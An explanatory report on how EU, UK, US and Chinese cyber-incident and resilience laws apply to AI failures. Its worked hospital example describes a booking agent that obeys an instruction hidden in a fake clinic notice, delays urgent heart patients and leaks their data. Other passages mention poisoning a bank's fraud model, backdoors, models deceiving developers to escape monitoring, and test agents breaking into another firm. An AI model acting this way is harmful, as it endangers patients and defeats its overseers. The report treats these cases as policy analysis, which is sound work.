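The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and it replaces the matching parts of NIS2 for these firms. Of the EU laws, it has the most demanding requirements for preparing for an attack.

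Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. DORA requires the insurer to keep a register of its technology contracts, which supervisors can request. If claims handling is a critical or important function, the insurer must also test the systems behind it every year and set a recovery time for them. DORA lets each firm set its own deadlines for installing patches, though the European Central Bank has told the banks it supervises to fix flaws faster.

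**Penetration tests.** Supervisors choose larger and riskier firms that must undergo a tougher test at least every three years. Hired attackers study who would want to harm the firm, then try to break into its live systems for at least 12 weeks, while most of the staff don't know it's a test. DORA doesn't require these testers to try prompt injection or data poisoning. They will do so only if an AI system supports a critical function and the firm's test plan includes that system.

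**Exit plans.** A firm must have a documented and tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. The plan must name an alternative and explain how the firm would move its data and work there. The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. That helps if the supplier's quality declines or it raises its prices. It would have helped less in June 2026, when a government order made Anthropic switch off two models the same day. A supplier can't promise to continue a service that the law forbids, so the insurer would have needed a fallback ready that evening.

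**Critical suppliers.** European financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical if many firms depend on it and would struggle to replace it. They then inspect the supplier directly and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For an imaginary supplier with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion:

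€36.5 billion ÷ 365 × 1% = €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

The first list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models. Supervisors could therefore inspect the cloud provider through which a bank uses Claude, but not Anthropic itself.

The insurer must report a serious incident to its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than about a day after noticing it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours later, and a final one within a month after that. DORA leaves most fines for financial firms to national law.

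### The Cyber Resilience Act: makers of software and devices

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on companies that make products containing software, from doorbells to programs that a hospital installs on its own machines. It doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own rules, or most services that customers use only over the internet.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design their products securely and repair flaws throughout a stated support period. Their reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn its national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours through a single filing on a shared platform. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.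 The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in that lets an attacker alter its updates.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the article that sets fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty applies for 15 months before the fines do.

Prompt injection does not fit this scheme well. It roughly meets the Act's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness that attackers can exploit, but no patch removes it completely. A manufacturer could warn the authorities about one planted instruction, block that wording and file its final report while the underlying weakness remained.

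### The EU AI Act and its delay

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that names specific types of attack on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained parts, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Under the same article, backups or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness.

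High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as sorting emergency calls, scoring job applicants and controlling safety in water or electricity supply. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including many medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. An organisation that uses the system must assign people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents.

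These duties were due to begin for the listed uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect and postponed them because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary of the *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (European Parliament, 2026).

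| What | New start date |
|---|---|
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already in use | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date |

The omnibus also narrows what counts as a "safety component", one of the routes into the high-risk category. A recital, or explanatory note, limits safety functions to those whose purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. An AI system intended only for efficiency or automation has no such function. An AI system that sets a water pump's speed to save electricity may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though an attacker could use it to damage the pump. Without some limit,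 almost every automated system in a waterworks might count as high-risk. But the test is based on what the provider intends the system to do, not on what an attacker could make it do.

The rule on staff training is weaker too. Organisations that use AI now only have to take measures that help their staff learn about it, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement.

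**Reporting serious incidents.** Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities when a system has led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 for most other cases. The omnibus postponed the chapter that sets out which systems are high-risk, without explicitly postponing Article 73, so in practice providers have almost nothing to report under the article before December 2027. Breaches of the main high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

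**The most capable models.** Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models by attacking them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models and the machines they run on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

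Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to file a first report within two days if their model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the article.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is meant to protect the public from dangerous models and to prevent the theft of those models. It doesn't require a developer to keep its service running, warn customers before withdrawing a model, or hold spare capacity for emergencies. A hospital that wants any of these has to negotiate them in its contract.

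### Britain's bill

Britain still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which predate NIS2. They cover operators of essential services, such as energy companies and large hospitals, and some digital services. These organisations must take proportionate security measures and have 72 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service. The maximum fine is £17 million.

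The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen these regulations. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it reached the Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's page on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told the Lords in July that the bill would extend the regulations to larger data centres, medium and large companies that manage other firms' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances.

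Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) sets out the proposed reporting rules. An organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a full report within 72 hours, both to its regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data centres, digital services and IT managers would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed. Significant security breaches would have to be reported even if the service had kept running. This change matters for AI because a tampered system can give wrong answers for days without going down.

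Fraudsters can exploit the customer notices, because a real warning to change your password looks much like a fake one. In a survey for Exclaimer, a company that sells email software, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the problem, but its advice to agree a trusted channel with customers beforehand is sound.

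Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. In the version introduced in 2025, a supplier qualified only if it sold directly to an essential or digital service that the law already covers and its failure could significantly affect the economy or daily life. A company that hosts patient records for hospitals could meet that test, but a developer whose model reaches hospitals inside another firm's product might not, even if every hospital in the country depended on the model.

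The bill as introduced would raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, most organisations won't face its new duties as soon as it passes, because many of the reforms need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act.

The government began to add AI to the bill late in its passage. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was considering how to get operators to identify and report near misses, and how to reduce AI risks that span several organisations (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Consultation and secondary legislation are to follow, according to Telecompaper's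 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. But a power over British companies alone would not cover most of the models that British services use. Still, neither the companies nor their customers can tell what the clause will require until ministers write the detailed rules.

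### Critical third parties in British finance

British regulators have had a separate regime for suppliers to the financial sector since 1 January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must set an impact tolerance for each important service it provides to financial firms, as banks do for their own services. It must also test whether it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions.

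A designated supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms it serves as soon as practicable. The regulators can't fine it, but they can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its work for financial firms or stop it from providing certain services. The last power is hard to use against a supplier that banks can't quickly replace.

The rules apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, a year after the regime began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

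### The deadlines in one place

The table includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because an attack on an AI system often exposes personal data. Britain has kept a similar law with the same 72-hour limit for reporting a breach. Unless the table gives another starting point, each time limit runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

| Law | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
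|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations to the national cyber team or regulator | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | Applies through national laws |
| DORA | Financial firms to their supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major; 24 hours at most | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month after that | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | Manufacturers to the national cyber team and ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround | Applies since 11 September |
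| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | The same | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | Applies since 11 September |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data to the data protection authority | 72 hours | As more facts emerge | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Updates under the code | Applies |
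| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to the national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A complete report if the first was partial | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Operators of essential services to their regulator | 72 hours | As the regulator asks | Applies |
| UK bill | A wider group to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours | 72 hours | Not yet law |
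| UK critical third parties | Designated suppliers to financial regulators and customers | As soon as practicable | Intermediate and final reports | Applies only after designation |

### The hospital under EU law

Suppose the hospital with the booking agent is in the EU. The agent followed an instruction hidden in a fake clinic notice. From Monday until a nurse noticed on Thursday morning, it gave urgent heart patients routine appointments and sent their details to a stranger.

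| Law | Does it apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes, if the delays could seriously harm patients | First warning by Friday morning, notification by Sunday morning, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Yes | Report to the data protection authority by Sunday morning; tell the patients promptly, since leaked health data puts them at high risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the hospital installed the agent as a software product | The manufacturer has 24 hours to report once it has reliable evidence of the attack |
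| AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not, even after 2027 | No duty to design against poisoned documents or to keep logs |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only to the model's developer, and only if serious harm results | The developer reports to the AI Office, if it ever hears of the case |
| DORA | No | Nothing |

The high-risk rules probably don't cover the agent, because booking outpatients isn't on the list of high-risk uses and ordinary scheduling software isn't a medical device. If its supplier sold it for deciding which emergency patients doctors see first, that use would be on the list. From December 2027, the supplier would then have to protect the agent against manipulated inputs. If the hospital counts as a public authority and had bought the agent before then, the deadline could be August 2030.

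Two authorities will want reports on Sunday morning. The cyber team needs to know how the attacker got in and whether other hospitals are at risk, while the data protection authority needs to know how many patients had their details leaked and what might happen to them. If the data protection authority fines the hospital, NIS2 bars the cybersecurity authority from fining it again for the same conduct.

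Several parts of the case fall between the laws:

- **The three days before anyone noticed.** Every deadline starts when the hospital becomes aware of the attack. A hospital that monitors its agent well has to report on Tuesday, while one that doesn't may never have to. NIS2's general duty to manage risk is the only pressure on the second hospital to look harder.
- **The fallback.** The hospital must have a continuity plan, but it never has to show that its clerks can make 400 bookings a day by hand. The insurer in the DORA example would have to test its plan.
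- **The near miss.** If a clerk had spotted the fake notice on Monday before the agent read it, the hospital wouldn't have had to tell anyone, although the same notice might be on its way to 50 other hospitals.
- **The model's developer.** The hospital doesn't have to inform the developer, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. The developer may never learn that its model obeyed the notice.
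- **Shared dependence.** Financial supervisors can use DORA's registers to see which suppliers many banks share. NIS2 creates no such register for hospitals, so health authorities may not know how many of them use the same model.

### One incident, several reports

Companies complain that these laws make them report the same event again and again. In the hospital's case the complaint is fair. If the agent is an installed product, the hospital sends three reports under NIS2 and one under the GDPR, and the manufacturer sends three more under the Cyber Resilience Act:

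3 + 1 + 3 = 7 reports about one fake notice.

A company that operates in several EU countries may have to file more reports, because each country has written NIS2 into its own law and designed its own forms. The first reports are due while the people who could answer the questions are busy stopping the attack. At a small hospital, the engineer who follows up on the notice may also have to fill in the forms.

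In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single point for reporting incidents, to be run by ENISA. An organisation would enter its information once, and the system would pass it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and the EU's laws on electronic identity and critical infrastructure. The Commission put this proposal in a separate bill from the AI omnibus, so it didn't become law with the AI changes in July 2026. It doesn't cover incident reports under the AI Act.

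A single reporting point would save typing and help organisations find the right authority. It wouldn't by itself align the laws' definitions of a serious incident or their reporting deadlines. The Commission proposed changing both for data breaches, so that organisations would report only those likely to put people at high risk and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The hospital would then have until Monday morning for its privacy report, but its NIS2 notification would still be due on Sunday.

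Some of the repetition is also useful. A three-sentence warning within 24 hours can alert other hospitals, and the final report can explain the cause once the hospital has had time to find it. Merging the two would mean a late warning or a poor explanation. It makes more sense to merge only the parts of reports that are due at the same time and require the same facts. The two reports due on Sunday morning could share one account of what happened and when, followed by answers to each authority's own questions.

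A shared reporting system would be an attractive target because it would hold details of unrepaired weaknesses. It would also be busiest during a large attack, when thousands of organisations might try to report on the same day. ENISA would need to protect it accordingly, and national cyber teams would still need a telephone number to use if it went down.

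## What do the United States and China require?

The United States still has no general requirement that infrastructure operators report attacks, on AI systems or anything else. In 2022 Congress passed a law to create one, but the rule that would bring it into force was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. Banks must already report serious failures within 36 hours, and California makes the largest AI developers report a short list of very grave incidents. China gives its most important operators one hour to report. It also requires AI services offered to the public to run continuously, a requirement that none of these American rules includes.

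### CIRCIA: the federal law without a rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) left the details of its reporting rules to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though a hospital or waterworks can do so voluntarily.

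The details below come from the rule CISA proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The final rule may be narrower, because many commenters asked for a smaller scope and less paperwork.

The proposed rule would cover any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too big to count as a small business. It would also cover some smaller ones, including water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, ambulance services for populations of at least 50,000, and all hospitals with 100 or more beds. CISA estimated in the proposal that the rule might apply to about 316,000 organisations. The rule has no category for AI companies, but a large developer would probably belong to the information technology sector and qualify by size alone.

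An operator would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes the incident has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying. It would then have to send updates until the incident is over.

### Does a corrupted model count as an incident?

Usually yes, if the corruption does real harm. The proposed definition doesn't mention AI. It covers any event that actually jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or jeopardises the system that holds it, "without lawful authority". An operator must report such an event if it leads to at least one of these results:

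- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the operator's work;
- a disruption of its business or of the goods and services it delivers;
- unauthorised access to its systems through a compromised supplier.

Model weights are information, so an attacker who alters them breaches the integrity of information. For most purposes, the attacker's method doesn't matter, because CISA wants to learn about new methods and didn't want a fixed list to exclude them. An attack that uses prompt injection can therefore count just as one that uses a stolen password can.

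In the hospital example, a booking agent obeyed a fake clinic notice and gave about 18 urgent heart patients routine appointments. It is debatable whether 18 wrong entries are a "substantial" loss of integrity, since CISA would consider the loss's type, volume, impact and duration. The danger to patients from the delays is a stronger reason to report. If the nurse's discovery on Thursday morning gave the hospital a reasonable belief that the incident had happened, its report would be due on Sunday morning. Separately, HIPAA, the health privacy law, gives the hospital up to 60 days to tell patients whose details leaked.

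Other cases are harder:

| Event | Would the operator have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a model that controls chemicals at a waterworks, making a dangerous release more likely | Very probably | Serious impact on safety |
| A clerk deletes the fake notice before the hospital's agent reads it | No | It did no actual harm |
| Engineers find a backdoor that nobody has triggered | Unclear | The model has been altered, but the alteration may not have had a reportable effect |
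| Thieves copy a hospital's prompts from its model provider | Unclear for the hospital; probably for a large provider | The supplier clause covers information in the hospital's own systems |
| A provider's faulty update silences an ambulance dispatcher's AI system | No, once the dispatcher knows the cause | Nobody acted unlawfully |
| A government lawfully orders a provider to withdraw a model, as in June 2026 | No | The government had lawful authority |

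If one of the stolen prompts contained a password and the thief used it to enter the hospital's network, the hospital would then have to report the access, because the supplier clause sets no minimum level of damage. CISA explains that a break-in at a supplier can harm the whole country even when each customer loses little.

CIRCIA's exclusion of accidents is a bigger gap for AI-dependent services. European law and the American rule for banks both count a faulty update as an incident if it does enough damage. Under CIRCIA, none of the nine organisations in the November outages would have had to report if they knew that no attacker was involved, so CISA would learn little about how many services one provider's mistakes can stop.

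Operators often don't know the cause within 72 hours, so CISA would require them to report if they reasonably believe that somebody may have acted unlawfully, even without proof. A dispatcher might therefore report in good faith on Sunday that an AI system has stopped responding, then tell CISA on Tuesday that the cause was a bad update.

### What CISA would receive

The report would include the dates when the incident began and when the operator noticed it, the products and versions the attacker exploited, and the defences that were in place. The two dates are particularly useful for attacks on AI because CISA could see from them whether, for example, hospitals regularly take three days to notice a misbehaving agent.

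The operator would also have to keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report. The proposal lists records from firewalls, web servers and other ordinary equipment, but not prompts, the documents a model consulted or its raw answers. An existing log of these would probably count as relevant evidence. But the operator doesn't have to create records it lacks, so a hospital that never logged its agent's prompts could comply fully and still have no record that explains the attack.

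CISA's voluntary form, which it revised on 9 November 2026, may have a similar weakness. Mascellino reports that the form now describes an intruder's behaviour using terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK mainly covers break-ins to ordinary networks, and MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. A hospital might have trouble using ATT&CK terms to describe an attack that consisted only of a notice containing instructions for its AI agent.

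**Enforcement.** The proposal sets no fine for failing to report. If an operator didn't report, CISA could ask it for information and, after at least 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If the operator ignored the subpoena, the attorney general could take it to court, where a judge could punish it for contempt. Federal contractors could also lose government work. CISA couldn't use these requests or subpoenas against state and local governments, so a city that runs its own waterworks would have to report but would face few consequences if it didn't.

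CISA relies more on protecting organisations that report. Regulators generally couldn't use a report to punish the organisation that sent it, and nobody could obtain the report through a freedom of information request. An operator that waited for a subpoena would lose these protections, and CISA could pass the operator's answers to prosecutors.

Many operators already report to another agency. CISA could accept that report in place of its own if the two agencies have an agreement, the report contains similar information, and the other agency requires it early enough for CISA to receive it by its own deadline. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

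### The 36-hour rule for banks

Since 2022 American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. The incident must have done actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. It must also have materially disrupted one of the following, or be reasonably likely to:

- services to a material portion of the bank's customers;
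- a line of business whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value;
- operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

The rule covers accidents as well as attacks. If the software bug that delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase in November was serious enough, the bank had to report it even though no intruder was involved.

A corrupted model is less certain to qualify as a reportable incident. Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's fraud detector so that it approves a few hundred bad payments. That breaches integrity, but a large bank could absorb the loss without material disruption and wouldn't have to tell its regulator. If the bank then switched the detector off and had to hold up millions of payments for manual checks, it would have to report the disruption caused by this fallback.

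Companies that provide certain services to banks must also notify their affected customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. This could help a bank whose AI supplier has an outage, but it applies only to services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, an old law written for firms that process cheques and keep accounts. Whether selling access to a model counts probably depends on what the bank uses the model for.

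The notice can be a telephone call or an email, with no set contents. That makes it easy to send during an emergency. It also means the notice probably contains too little to replace a CIRCIA report, so a bank could end up filing both.

### California and New York: the largest developers

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Covered developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering.

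A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning roughly that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage;
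- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The first item is so narrow that a developer wouldn't have to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, unless somebody was hurt. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code have promised to report such a theft within five days. CIRCIA would probably also cover it, as a substantial loss of confidentiality, once its rule takes effect.

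OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone. The break-in would count under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. A provider outage doesn't count, even if it affects many hospitals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it gives them 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The shorter deadline makes little difference if developers must report only what is on the same narrow list. Both laws also face political risk because President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict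 with federal policy.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies accepted four layers of protection for their most advanced models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord allows for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

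"Morally binding" means nobody can enforce the accord in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord now has deadlines. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have a common standard to audit against. If the standards are specific, the auditors' first reports could still be useful. If they are vague, each auditor will have to decide what is good enough while being paid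 by the company it audits.

All four layers concern how a company controls its own models. A company could pass every audit and still leave its customers without a service. The accord doesn't commit the companies to:

- warn customers before withdrawing a model, or keep the old version available while they switch;
- set a limit on how long the service may be down;
- reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services during a shortage;
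- tell customers promptly about a breach or about a fault that makes answers worse.

It also covers only six companies. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds host many other firms' models, didn't sign. Neither did the smaller inference providers, the kind of company where Dragos caught thieves copying customers' prompts.

### China's reporting rules

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes almost every organisation of any size. An incident can come from an attack, a software defect, a breakdown or a natural disaster, so a provider's faulty update can count as one.

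Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major power grids and payment systems, must report to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours and everyone else has four. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later. It must also send a full analysis within 30 days of finishing its response.

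These limits apply only to incidents graded "relatively major" or worse. An incident can reach that grade by leaking the personal data of more than a million people, causing direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or tampering with important data in a way that threatens national security or social stability. The hospital incident, with its 18 misplaced heart patients, would probably fall below every threshold, so China's rules would not require a report despite having the shortest deadline. The American rule, which allows more time, probably would.

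Subtle corruption of an AI system's output is hard to grade because the thresholds are mostly based on outages, data leaks and financial losses. If a system gives slightly wrong answers for a month, the operator may not know which grade applies until it has traced the damage, and the one-hour reporting limit does little to speed up that work.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the planned standards

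China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no specific duty for an operator whose model has been attacked.

The law's older duties matter more here. They require operators of critical information infrastructure to keep disaster-recovery backups of important systems and databases, write emergency plans and practise them regularly. These duties can cover an AI system that supports such infrastructure, but the law doesn't require operators to hold a drill with the AI switched off. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for security failures with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

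Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to provide a safe, stable and continuous service. This is the closest thing in either country to a continuity duty on AI companies, but it sets no maximum length for an outage and requires no test. The duty doesn't cover AI systems that a company builds for its own staff, so it may not apply to the tools used inside a hospital or power station.

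On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, so their effect will depend on which kind the government chooses. The new standards could let inspectors check whether providers meet the vague duty of continuous service, for example by setting a recovery time.

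### How the two systems compare

Suppose an organisation realises at 9 a.m. on a Thursday that it has had an incident serious enough to report. The table shows how long it has under each rule.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, critical infrastructure | Operator to its sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour | Thursday, 10 a.m. |
| China, most other organisations | Operator to the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours | Thursday, 1 p.m. |
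| US bank rule | Bank to its main federal regulator | 36 hours | Friday, 9 p.m. |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Infrastructure operator to CISA | 72 hours | Sunday, 9 a.m. |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large AI developer to the state | 72 hours | Sunday, 9 a.m. |
| California | Developer of a very large model to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Friday, 15 days later; Friday, 9 a.m. if lives are in danger |

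A report due within an hour can warn other operators while an attack is still spreading, but it will rarely contain more than a guess at the cause. Operators can learn something useful in three days, but a warning would then come too late. The EU asks for both kinds of report.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Banks and the largest AI developers now; perhaps 316,000 infrastructure organisations under CIRCIA | Nearly everyone who runs a network, with stricter duties for critical infrastructure |
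| Speed of reporting | 36 hours to 15 days in most cases | 1 to 4 hours |
| Continuity duties | Set sector by sector; none specifically for AI providers | Backups and drills for critical infrastructure; "continuous" service from public generative AI |
| Enforcement | Subpoenas under CIRCIA; bank supervision; state fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | Fines of up to 10 million yuan; authorities can also suspend a business or revoke its licence |

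In the United States, continuity duties are scattered across separate rules. HIPAA requires hospitals to have a plan for protecting and accessing patients' electronic records in an emergency, and large power companies must regularly test their plans for recovering their control systems. Neither duty was written with AI in mind. A hospital could satisfy HIPAA by keeping a good backup of its records, even if it didn't know how its clerks would make 400 bookings a day by hand.

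The fines in both countries are small for a leading AI company. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. China's power to suspend a business is a much bigger threat, but using it against an AI provider would cut off the customers the rules are meant to protect.

The two countries also differ in how they treat an operator that reports an attack. In China, the operator reports to authorities that can punish it, though they can reduce or waive the penalty if it took reasonable precautions and reported on time. Under CIRCIA, the report goes to an agency that mostly can't use it against the operator. An American operator would have less reason to hide an attack than a Chinese one, but it would also risk less by hiding it.

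## How can governments and the public prepare for a failure of national scale?

Most of what a government needs in an AI emergency would help in any emergency. It has to find out quickly what has failed, put somebody in charge and reach the public when websites are down. A few abilities are specific to AI, such as rationing computing capacity and switching off an AI system without stopping the services that use it. Published plans concentrate on catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, and cover outages at large providers in much less detail. No government seems to have published results from an exercise in which essential services lost their AI systems.

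### The first hours, days and weeks

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a winter Monday, the largest model provider in a medium-sized country starts giving some customers wrong answers. Its customers include hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and firms that write software for town councils. At 9 a.m. the provider shuts down its entire service.

| When | What the government has to do | What it needs to have ready |
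|---|---|---|
| First hours | Find out what has failed and who uses it; put someone in charge; tell people how to get urgent help | Lists of which services use which models; a named lead department; alerts that work without the internet |
| First days | Order systems isolated or restored; direct computing capacity to essential services; compare notes with other governments | Legal powers; a priority list; contacts abroad |
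| First weeks | Trace and correct wrong records; bring services back in order of urgency; publish the cause | Logs, spare staff and independent investigators |

When a widely used AI model fails, officials will hear from angry hospitals and councils before they see what the complaints have in common. The causes of several American outages in November were still in dispute weeks later. Without a list of who uses which model, officials would have to phone around to ask. Ten people calling 200 hospitals, at ten minutes a call, would need more than three hours. Many hospitals still won't know which model they use, because it is inside a product they bought.

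Governments can prepare by deciding in advance who will lead the response. If an AI system used in hospitals failed, the health ministry, the digital ministry, the cybersecurity agency and the police could all claim that role. Britain names a lead department for each major risk. In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating serious cyber incidents and what is now CISA in charge of helping the victims. The FBI would have little to investigate if the cause were a faulty update, but nobody may know the cause at first. One workable arrangement is for the cybersecurity agency to lead on the AI system while the health ministry decides how hospitals operate without it.

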